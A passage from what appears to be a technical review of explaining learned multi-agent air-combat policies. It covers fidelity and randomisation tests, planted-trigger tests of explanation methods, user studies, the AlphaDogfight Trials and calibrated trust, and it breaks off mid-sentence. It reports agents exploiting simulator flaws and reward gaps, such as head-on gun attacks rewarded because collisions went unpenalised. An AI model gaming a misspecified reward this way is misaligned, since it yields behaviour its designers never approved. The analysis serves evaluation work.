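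In the invented example, the Shapley shares for Blue 1's order were −0.075 for Red 1, +0.525 for Red 2 and +0.15 for Blue 2. A simpler explanation would give each aircraft the drop that occurs when its data alone go missing, which is −0.05, +0.65 and +0.25. If known data count as 1 and missing data as 0, the two explanations predict these drops:

| Data removed | Actual drop | Predicted by Shapley shares | Predicted by simple shares |
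|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | −0.05 | −0.075 | −0.05 |
| Red 2 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Blue 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Red 1 and Red 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Red 1 and Blue 2 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Red 2 and Blue 2 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.90 |

When the analyst removes one aircraft's data at a time, the simple shares have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley shares 0.009. Removing two at a time raises the infidelity of the simple shares to 0.014 but leaves the Shapley shares at 0.009, so the ranking reverses. Neither explanation contains a mistake. Red 2 and Blue 2 matter more together than separately, and a list of three numbers cannot represent that. A published fidelity score therefore means little unless the researchers state what they removed.

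As with Shapley values, removing inputs can leave the network with a combination that no real formation could produce. Removing the same number of randomly chosen inputs shows how much of the change in behaviour comes from these unrealistic combinations.

### Randomising the network

To check whether an explanation reflects what the commander learned, an analyst can replace the commander's trained weights with random numbers, produce the explanation again and compare the two. If they look alike, the explanation doesn't depend on the training, so it can't describe what the commander learned. Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 by applying it to saliency maps for image classifiers.

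*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) tests two saliency methods by randomising the model's layers. This destroyed the model's accuracy, which on its own would have made both methods look faithful. Comparing the saliency maps from before and after randomisation showed that only one method, Ablation CAM, was faithful.

For Blue 1, a chart might put Red 2 first only because its distance is in metres, which makes it a much larger number than any angle. The test would catch this, because the chart would probably put Red 2 first for a randomised commander too. The test takes little compute, since it needs the network and some recorded situations but no new engagements.

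Passing the randomisation test proves little, though. A chart could change completely after randomisation and still show the wrong aircraft both times. The test also can't expose a poor decision tree, because a tree trained to imitate a randomised commander will differ from the original tree even if both fit badly.

### Changing the situation to test a claim

Early researchers who used saliency maps to study game-playing agents often inferred the agents' strategies directly from the maps. In the Atari game Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) used saliency maps to describe agents as pursuing this strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers were using such maps and found that the explanations they drew from them were often subjective and impossible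 to disprove.

Atrey and colleagues turned each explanation into a prediction about the game, then changed the game to see whether the prediction held. In one test, they mirrored the wall in Breakout. If an agent has learned about tunnels in general, its saliency map should still highlight the tunnel when it appears on the other side. Popular explanations often failed such tests, and the researchers concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting what to test next than for explaining an agent's behavior.

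The same approach can test the explanation "the commander broke off because an enemy was close behind". If this is right, mirroring the whole engagement left to right should change neither the order nor Red 2's share. Moving Red 2 from behind Blue 1 to well ahead of it, at the same distance, should reduce the share and probably change the order. By contrast, "the commander recognised a deteriorating situation" is compatible with any result, so no experiment could support it.

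These tests are the most convincing of the three because they change what the explanation describes while keeping the inputs consistent. They also take the most work. Someone has to write down the prediction before running the simulator, or they could make almost any result fit the explanation afterwards.

### Newer benchmarks

Recent work such as *ReShap* (2026) still evaluates surrogate policies by how often they agree with the original policy, a rate that can change a great deal with the situations tested. *xSRL* (2024) measured how well its explanations captured several agents, and action fidelity for one agent fell to 42.8 percent when an adversary attacked it. Fighters always face an adversary, so a fidelity score from undisturbed flight could be far too high.

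Summaries that group similar situations are harder to score. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points out that they often come from a limited set of recordings and typically lack a formal check of how closely they match the policy or how well they apply to new situations.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations written in ordinary language. Its benchmark has 41 scenarios in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, with questions about why an agent acted, what it would do under other conditions and what it plans. A language model derives five predictions from each explanation, each consisting of a claim, a change to the situation and the action that should follow. The benchmark then makes the change and checks what the agent does. If this method were applied to Blue 1, the explanation about Red 2 might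 yield the prediction "move Red 2 back to 9 km, and the order will be attack".

This is close to what Atrey and colleagues did by hand, but much faster. Its main weakness is that each explanation is tested on a different set of changes. The paper acknowledges that an explanation making a few simple claims may therefore get easier tests than one describing a broader policy. For example, "Blue 1 attacks when an enemy is right in front of it" would probably score well without being useful.

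All of these tests compare an explanation with the policy's behaviour, because nobody knows what the network is computing. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, want a test system whose workings are complex but completely known. They took the idea from Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Even with perfect data, those methods found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised.

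Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that gradient methods can trace any pixel back to the program and memory. Their two versions match the reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. They have shown that such tracing is feasible on the path from joystick to screen, but have not yet ranked any explanation methods. The known mechanism is also the console's, not that of an agent that learned to play on it, and checking explanations of a learned policy requires knowing something about what the policy learned.

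### Planting a rule and looking for it

An analyst can test explanation methods by training a policy to follow a particular rule and then checking which methods find that rule. Maier and colleagues note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps only once, in a case where they had inserted the relevant feature themselves.

For a team like Blue, the procedure could have five steps:

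1. Choose a trigger that no pilot would guess, such as "defend whenever the nearest friendly aircraft is below 2,000 metres".
2. Train one commander with a bonus for following this rule, and an otherwise identical commander without it.
3. Check that the first commander learned the rule. Place the friendly aircraft at 2,100 metres and then at 1,900 metres, change nothing else, and compare the orders.
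4. Give recorded defend orders to analysts who don't know the rule. In half of them the trigger caused the order, and in the other half the friendly aircraft was high and the commander had some other reason.
5. Count how often each method puts the friendly aircraft's height first, in both halves.

The rule is deliberately absurd. If the trigger were an enemy close behind, an analyst could pass the test by thinking like a pilot and making a plausible guess. The third step matters because low aircraft may also tend to be slow, so the commander might have learned to respond to speed instead of altitude.

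Suppose the check succeeds. The share of defend orders jumps from 4 to 97 percent as the friendly aircraft drops below 2,000 metres, and stays at 4 percent for the other commander. These invented results are for 100 orders in each half:

| Method | Height named when it caused the order | Height named when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 31 | 4 |
| Shapley shares | 88 | 6 |
| Smallest change that flips the order | 93 | 3 |
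| Decision tree that lacks the friendly aircraft's height | 0 | 0 |
| Always naming the enemy behind | 0 | 0 |

Saliency does badly because the threshold is sharp. Once the friendly aircraft is well below 2,000 metres, a small change in its height makes no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. The decision tree fails because its inputs don't include the right measurement.

The false attribution rates in the second column matter more than they seem to. Suppose that in ordinary engagements the trigger causes only 20 of every 1,000 defend orders. Shapley shares would rank the height first in about 18 of those 20, but also in 6 percent of the other 980, or about 59 orders. An analyst who saw the height at the top of the chart and concluded that it caused the order would be right less than one time in four.

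A planted rule is also simpler than most tactics, which probably depend on several measurements at once and have no sharp threshold. A method that finds the rule may therefore still miss real tactics, though one that fails to find it is unlikely to do better on them. Rules with two conditions would be closer to real tactics. If the test includes reward decomposition, the bonus must not appear as a separate part of the reward, because anyone could then read the rule off the chart.

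### From finding a fault to fixing it

Researchers have already tested whether explanations help people find a fault planted in an agent. In a 2021 study, Olson and colleagues hid the player's own ship from an agent that played Space Invaders. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent after they saw examples of slightly altered situations in which the agent would act differently.

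Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose going one step further and measuring whether an explanation helps someone repair the agent. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, the repairer is a language model that writes code. It receives a broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as it likes within a budget. The planted faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent short-sighted. The score is

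(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

limited to between 0 and 1, where P is the agent's performance after the repair, with the fault, and before anyone planted the fault. Suppose a sound Blue team wins 90 percent of its engagements, a faulty one 60 percent and a repaired one 81 percent. The repair scores 0.7. If the same repairer reaches 75 percent without any explanation, for a score of 0.5, the explanation method gets credit for only the remaining 0.2.

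That comparison is the best feature of the design, because a capable programmer can fix many faults by reading the code. Rachum and colleagues even expect some methods to do harm by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause. They have published the design without results. It covers single agents and traffic lights rather than combat, and a chart that helps a language model may not help a person.

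### What people learn from different explanations

Only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Milani and colleagues surveyed included a user study. The studies that compare explanation methods have mostly used simple games and people with no special knowledge of AI.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used the task closest to combat in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a small strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chose which object to attack, and recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of them computer science majors. Participants predicted each of 14 choices and then saw what the agent did. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing each part of the expected reward, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions.

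Only the group shown both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group shown neither. Across all the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086). The two also drew attention to different things. All eight people who noticed that the agent overestimated the penalties for hitting friendly units had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to destruction, 10 had seen saliency maps. Participants' success at predicting the next attack varied widely from one decision to another, and no group improved with practice.

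*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS clips. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pac-Man. They said which of two rewards each agent put first, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. In the study, reward bars improved the answers in both games. Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random helped only in Pac-Man.

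Combining HIGHLIGHTS clips with reward bars was no better overall than reward bars alone, but may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent that valued speed somewhat more than changing lanes, people were right 55 percent of the time with both, 44 percent with bars for random moments, 26 percent with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18 percent with random clips alone. The task favoured the bars because they show almost exactly what people were asked about. A question about how the agent behaves in a crisis might have favoured the clips. In an earlier study by Huber and colleagues, adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS clips helped little, partly because people found the maps hard to interpret.

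The least favorable results come from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

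| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Next action described in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the videos were clearly useful for all four goals. People shown the expected rewards did better than chance mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, which made it easy to identify. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals, so people were drawing a consistent but mistaken conclusion from what the network responded to.

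*Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced this type of saliency map, had reported that people found it easier to interpret than earlier ones, partly on the basis of a study with chess. The two results are compatible because a map of the pieces that matter for one chess move can be easy to read and still be a poor guide to an agent's long-term goal. For Blue, evidence that a method answers the pilot's question, "why this order?", doesn't show that it answers the developer's question about what the aircraft is pursuing.

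### Confidence, ratings and trust

The last two columns of the table suggest that asking people whether they liked an explanation is a poor way to evaluate it. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the videos, although it was barely better than guessing. The more confident they were about it, the less often they were right, apart from small differences in the middle of the scale. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported ratings can't establish whether an explanation works. The motorway and Pac-Man studies support this conclusion, since reward bars improved people's answers without making them more satisfied than HIGHLIGHTS clips did. The studies of robot teams by Boggess and colleagues also support it.

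Users' trust can also fail to match their understanding. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained extra networks to estimate how strongly each source of reward influences an agent in a given situation. Software turns the estimates into sentences, for example that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer. In a grid world, 81 people predicted which way an agent would go. The researchers ensured that everyone's first prediction was wrong, so that they had something to learn from the explanation.

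Of those who read these sentences, 86 percent got both of the remaining predictions right, compared with 67 percent of those who saw average Q-values, 63 percent who saw a heat map and 55 percent who saw no explanation. Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. The sentences also had the highest average rating for clarity, completeness, usefulness and every other quality in the survey except trust. People may have been sensible not to trust the agent more, even though they understood it better, because it had just surprised them.

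The same paper reports both kinds of test, which is rare. The sum of the extra networks' estimates predicted the agent's action only 72 percent of the time, though this rose above 90 percent where the influences were strongest. The explanations that helped people most therefore did not always match the policy. That is tolerable in a grid world, but might not be for the commander's rare defend orders.

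Experts might respond differently from people recruited online. *CausalXRL* (2026) includes a study with domain experts, who found its causal diagrams useful for interpreting an agent's strategy. The paper calls this evidence exploratory. No participants in the comparative studies above were asked to decide when to let an agent act and when to step in, as a pilot flying with Blue would have to.

### What pilots want, and what nobody has tested

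Researchers have asked fighter pilots what they want from learned agents in simulator training. They interviewed three experienced pilots and then surveyed 25, drawn from the Swedish Air Force and the test pilots of the aircraft manufacturer Saab. The pilots rated a list of statements on a scale of 1 to 10 for three stages of training: learning a new aircraft, practising tactical procedures and preparing for missions.

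Most of their wishes depended on the stage of training. Challenging opponents and advanced tactics matter little to someone learning the controls but a great deal in mission training. Being able to explain an agent's behaviour, however, scored highly at every stage. The survey asked specifically about explanations in debriefing, such as why an agent fired a missile.

The pilots also wanted agents to make believable mistakes, as human instructors do on purpose to give trainees something to exploit. This makes explanations more necessary and harder to check. If Blue 1 breaks off a good attack, the instructor has to know whether doing so was a planned mistake, a sound decision or a fault in the policy, and the three may look identical in the simulation.

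The researchers also ran a small experiment in which three simulator engineers each flew five short missions to intercept intruders, with two learned agents as teammates. Two of the engineers were experienced pilots, but none was a fighter pilot. The mixed teams succeeded 80 percent of the time, as often as teams of agents alone. The main complaint was that an agent heading for the same intruder as the human didn't always switch to another. The researchers suggested having agents select a target instead of a turn rate, so that a data link could show the choice to everyone. They didn't test whether this or any other explanation would help.

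No published study appears to have tested explanations of a learned air-combat team on military pilots. The Swedish survey asked pilots what they want without showing them an explanation. The Brazilian pilots who recognised mutual support in simulated F-16s judged recordings of the flying, not explanations of it. The work on splitting rewards in dogfights compared the results with what its researchers thought a pilot would prefer. The evidence on whether explanations help people therefore comes from students, online participants and a few experts in other fields.

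A modest study could fill this gap. Suppose pilots can predict 60 percent of the commander's orders without an explanation and 75 percent with one. Researchers would need about 150 answers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which 15 pilots could supply by answering ten questions each. Answers from the same pilot tend to be similar, so each group might realistically need twice as many pilots.

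A third group should receive false explanations that look just as convincing, such as charts taken from other engagements. If these pilots predict as well as those with the true charts, the benefit came from having something to think about. If they do worse than pilots with no explanation, the difference is also a measure of how much damage a wrong explanation can do.

### A checklist for published explanations

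These questions apply to any paper that claims to explain a team of trained agents. A paper that leaves several unanswered may still contain a good idea, but nobody should rely on its explanations yet.

1. What did the researchers explain? A result for one aircraft, or for a team in StarCraft, is only a reason to try the method on a team of fighters.
2. Which policy does the explanation describe, the commander or a low-level one?
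3. What result would prove the explanation wrong? If there is none, the other questions hardly matter.
4. Did the researchers change the situation and compare the outcome with a prediction they had already made?
5. Who chose the examples? Three convincing charts picked by the method's inventors are worth less than 50 picked at random.
6. Is there a fidelity figure for each kind of order, and for engagements against opponents that the policy never met in training?
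7. How well would a trivial explanation score, such as "always attack" or a random ranking of the inputs?
8. Has the method found a rule that someone planted, and how often does it report one that isn't there?
9. Did people predict, diagnose or repair something, or did they only give ratings? Was there a group without any explanation?
10. Were people more often right when they felt sure? If not, the explanation may be dangerous in a cockpit even if it raises the average score.

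## Trust, safety and alignment with human tactics

Armed forces want explanations of how teams of trained agents behave so that pilots know when they can rely on a team and test engineers can find dangerous behavior before an enemy does. Human commanders want to see that the team's tactics fit their intent, which is what they want an operation to achieve and at what risk. The tactics should also fit doctrine, the official guidance on how a force fights.

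The AlphaDogfight Trials show how hard it can be to judge an unfamiliar tactic. A learned agent beat an expert pilot 5–0, partly with head-on gun attacks that pilots may not practise. The trials were one-on-one, so they are only indirect evidence about teams.

### Who beat the pilot

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for a larger programme in which an agent would handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. Eight teams trained agents to fly a simulated F-16 armed only with a gun. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the organisers' side. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its agent then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight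 Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the same result.

Some papers nevertheless credit Lockheed Martin with a 5–0 win over a pilot. Pierron and Lahire do so while noting that its agent came second to Heron's. They are probably right, because the Lockheed team's own paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), reports that each of the top four teams could play the pilot and that Lockheed's agent also won 5–0. DARPA's announcement mentions only Heron's match, but DeMay and colleagues write that the "top teams" beat expert pilots.

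Lockheed published its agent's rewards in detail, whereas the organisers and the press mainly described how Heron's agent flew. An explanation of Lockheed's agent may not apply to Heron's.

### A discovery, a simulator flaw or a breach of norms?

Heron's agent scored quick kills at the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters pass each other. Banger survived the early merges only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight. A Navy squadron commander who reviewed the match in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the pilot.

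The same commander explains why a human would rarely try this attack. Training rules prohibit gunshots from the forward quarter because two aircraft pointing at each other may collide, so most pilots never form the habit. A head-on pass also leaves only about three seconds to aim, fire and avoid the other aircraft. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a document for pilots of a training jet, contains the same ban. Banger flew for the Air Force, so the Navy document shows the reasoning behind such bans but not the exact rules Banger trained under.

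The least convincing interpretation of the tactic is that it breached norms, because the bans exist to keep people alive in training. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* likewise calls the requirement to stay 500 feet from other aircraft a training rule, and adds that pilots in real combat must consider their adversary. The agent also broke no rule of the contest. The norm would matter if the same agent flew in a live exercise, where a head-on attack could kill the pilot it was training.

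According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which entered a rival agent, one of its researchers took the attacks as a sign of what the AI had learned on its own. This view has some merit, since the Navy commander writes that the goal at the merge is always to shoot first, and the agent exploited an opportunity that human training leaves unused. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes a DARPA commentator who credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability".

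But the simulator made the tactic unusually attractive. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second to any aircraft inside the gun's 2° cone as

D = (3000 − d) / 2500, for a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet.

At a range of 1,000 feet, the damage was 0.8 per second, whether the attacker was behind or in front of the target. The agent only had to keep its nose on the target, rather than fire bullets and wait for them to arrive. A fight ended when an aircraft ran out of health, flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet or reached the time limit, and the published rules include no penalty for a collision. The agents also knew both aircraft's positions perfectly, which Aviation Today (2020) points out never happens in real combat.

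In most fights of the final, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Heron's agent finished with little health left. The contest counted this as a full win for Heron, although an air force might count it as one aircraft destroyed and another barely able to fly home.

On this evidence, the head-on attack worked well under the contest's rules, which favoured it. It may also work in real aircraft, but the trials can't show that.

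### How a reward removes a human preference

Lockheed's agent shows one way such a tactic can arise. A selector chose among three low-level policies ten times a second. One policy steered toward the control zone, the area behind an enemy where the enemy cannot shake off its pursuer. The other two were "shooters", one aggressive and one conservative.

The control-zone policy's position reward, written with ATA and AA, is

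r = (ATA/180° − 2) · S(AA) − ATA/180° + 1,

where S rises steeply from almost 0 to almost 1 as AA passes 90°. In a perfect tail chase both angles are zero and the reward is about +1. Nose to nose, with an ATA of zero and an AA of 180°, it is about −1. The shooters instead received −(ATA/180°)^(4/9), which is zero in both positions. Pope and colleagues attribute the shooters' attacks from all sides, including head-on, to this missing dependence on AA. The shooters also lost reward when an enemy had them in its sights, so a head-on pass paid off mainly for an aircraft that aimed better than its opponent.

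The selector's reward also changed between versions. It penalised a large AA in the first six versions of the agent, but the seventh dropped that penalty and added a third low-level policy. Wins minus losses over 300 test fights rose from 95 to 111, though it isn't clear which change helped because both were made at once. The selector's reward no longer included a preference that pilots learn early, for getting behind the enemy, and this happened during an ordinary search for better results.

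DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards of this kind often encourage unintended behaviour. The Swiss three-dimensional system could have the same problem, because its gun is equally deadly from every direction. A team like Blue might therefore learn head-on attacks without anyone deciding that they were acceptable.

### Which explanation could tell

Attribution could reveal that AA has almost no influence on a shooter's controls. This would show that the policy ignores the direction of attack, but not whether it should. Reward decomposition could show which part of the reward encourages the attack, but it could not reveal that the designers had left out a collision penalty.

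A behaviour summary is the best tool for finding breaches of norms. An analyst could write the training rule as a condition on ATA, AA and distance, then count the violations in the recorded fights. Someone has to choose the rule first, because explanation methods can't determine what pilots consider unacceptable.

Only a counterfactual experiment that changes the simulator can separate a discovery from a simulator flaw. These tests would help:

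| Change | Result that suggests a discovery | Result that suggests a simulator flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise and delay to the enemy's position | The agent still hits in most head-on passes | Its aim fails |
| Let a collision destroy both aircraft | It fires and turns away in time | It often collides |
| Retrain it with a large penalty for damage | It still attacks head-on | It waits for a shot from behind |

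The organisers and the Lockheed team report no such tests. Lockheed did analyse why its agent lost the final. The agent scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's but from farther away, so each did less damage. It also tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass. Pope and colleagues suspect this behaviour came from training with ten times the normal health, which made long fights worthwhile. They also never gave the agent its opponent's health as an input, so it could not detect when one more shot would win.

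An attribution chart would have missed this second cause, because it can only rank inputs that exist. Retraining the agent with normal health and the missing input added would test the diagnosis. Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Heron also analysed recorded flights and held debriefs with a subcontractor to find performance problems. At both companies, the documented diagnosis came from people studying recordings.

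### Whose idea of acceptable risk?

A tactic can be effective and still conflict with what a human commander wants. In the worked engagement's invented simulations, forcing Blue 1 to attack raised its chance of being lost from 20 to 50 percent but barely changed the team's chance of winning. The order to defend is right if the commander wants every aircraft back, but it may be wrong if Red 1 is about to bomb a city.

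The learned commander can't adapt to the purpose of a mission because it receives no data about it. Its reward sets a fixed trade-off in which the best possible kill exactly offsets the loss of an aircraft. Separating kills from losses lets a human commander see this trade-off and object to it. Changing it requires retraining, unless the designers had already made acceptable risk one of the policy's inputs.

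Pope and colleagues argue that their more cautious agent could make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most. They made this argument after losing to a less cautious agent, but it is fair, because the contest measured who won and a force choosing a wingman would also care about the losses suffered in winning.

Agreement with doctrine is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because agents can follow familiar tactics for reasons that fail in an unfamiliar situation. A tactic that surprises pilots may also be sound, so doctrine is most useful for deciding which behaviour to investigate first.

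### Relying on a system the right amount

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. Suppose the learned commander gives the best order 95 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time when a second enemy closes from behind. An experienced pilot chooses the best order 85 percent of the time overall and 75 percent of the time in that situation. The pilot should usually accept the commander's orders but overrule them when a second enemy closes from behind. A pilot who knew only the overall figures would accept the commander's orders there too.

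Psychologists call relying on a machine too much *automation bias*, and rejecting its good advice *algorithm aversion*. Both have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and three people died. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. By contrast, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and the crew rejected that information, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

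In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used such advice. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

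People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The curve shows reliance rather than over-reliance, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by following advice.

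The later study by Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the public group in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent.

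The paper describes basing those percentages only on rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals don't fit that description. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 702 people would produce about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 1,592. The 45 percent therefore probably includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed, which doesn't show aversion. The paper's statistical model gives a clearer comparison, since it includes only rounds with wrong AI advice. It estimates that cadets followed that advice 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent.

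Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain this large difference, though they can't prove it. The cadets also did much better in practice (77 percent against 52), and they took part in 2025, three years after the public. The model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but not for everything that changed in those three years.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as justified confidence. But the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, and trusting a claim of testing is sensible only if the claim is true.

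Neither experiment showed participants an explanation, so neither tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They also cite research in which people over-relied more often on an aid that was constantly accurate than on one whose accuracy varied. Pilots could therefore be least prepared for the rare mistakes of a commander that is nearly always right.

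### Readable by design or proved by testing

Researchers disagree about whether explanations are the right basis for trust. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against after-the-fact explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that always matched a network would make the network unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users won't know which. She recommends using models that people can read directly.

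Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Many models often fit such data almost equally well, and some are likely to be simple. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules about age and criminal history predicts rearrest about as well as a complicated commercial product.

The ethicist Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that demonstrated accuracy and reliability in a clearly defined use matter most, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand may lead to deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have often gone wrong by trusting a plausible theory over a careful trial.

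A well-known medical case counts against relying on accuracy alone. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A system that used it to send those patients home would have been deadly. The rule would have improved the model's accuracy on the same hospitals' records, but a doctor could spot the mistake by reading it. London's defenders can reply that a proper trial would test the decisions themselves, not just predictions about old records.

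Most of the evidence for Rudin's argument comes from tables of data, not from flying. Even on a simple grid, the drones that Farooq and Iqbal studied needed decision trees of about 1,800 questions each. A commander choosing among three orders is much closer to Rudin's examples than a policy that moves the stick and rudder 50 times a second.

### The dispute applied to combat

Testing works best when the test cases are numerous and resemble future ones. The 5–0 score is weak evidence. Even if the five fights were independent and equally difficult, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the agent wins at least 55 percent of such fights (because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). The fights were probably not independent, since Banger lasted longest in the fifth.

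Rare events require far more tests. If a team completes n trials without a disaster, we can be 95 percent confident that its disaster rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes around 3,000 trials without a disaster. If the dangerous situation comes up in one engagement in 50, ordinary testing would need about 150,000 engagements to produce that many cases. A simulator can start every run in the dangerous situation, but only after somebody has identified it as dangerous.

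Even a large number of trials can't establish what a new enemy will do. Lockheed trained its agent against 30 different opponents as well as itself, and chose its final version by testing it against three that resembled earlier rivals. That version won 191 of its 300 test fights and lost 57. It then lost the final 16–4 to an opponent that attacked differently. Medicine rarely faces this problem, with exceptions such as bacteria that evolve resistance. London's argument is therefore weaker in combat than in the cases it was made for.

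Readable policies help because readers know things the simulator leaves out. A pilot who read the rule "if the enemy is ahead and in range, keep pointing at it" would immediately ask about collisions. Running millions more fights would not reveal that risk if the simulator doesn't model collisions.

But readability can't replace testing. Readers may miss how several sensible rules interact, and pilots might have rejected the head-on attack just because it was unfamiliar. For a team like Blue, the most reasonable arrangement is a readable commander above heavily tested low-level policies. Engineers would use the readers' doubts to choose which situations to test. This arrangement wouldn't fully satisfy Rudin, because the policies that fly the aircraft would remain unreadable.

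### Too late for the cockpit, and true only in the simulator

Lockheed's agent would choose among its policies 30 times in a three-second head-on pass, so a pilot would not have time to read explanations of its choices, just as there would be no time to read explanations of the Swiss commander's orders. During the fight, a pilot could use at most a simple warning that the team has done badly in this kind of situation.

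Even a completely faithful explanation may give a reason that holds only in the simulator. For example, an agent might attack head-on because simulated damage doesn't depend on direction, which could be false of real guns. In a real aircraft, the network would make the same choice and the explanation would still describe its training correctly, but the attack might no longer make sense.

The hardware can also change the outcome of an engagement. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks, given identical inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team largely avoided the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. An investigator who replays an engagement on another computer could have the same problem and end up explaining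 events that did not happen in the original.

### What an enemy could learn

Readable tactics are useful to an enemy as well. Suppose that Blue 1, with an enemy behind it, breaks left 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. It survives 20 percent of the time if the enemy guesses the direction correctly and 70 percent if not. Against an enemy who guesses at random, it survives 45 percent of the time. An enemy who has read an accurate summary will always guess left, and Blue 1's chance falls to

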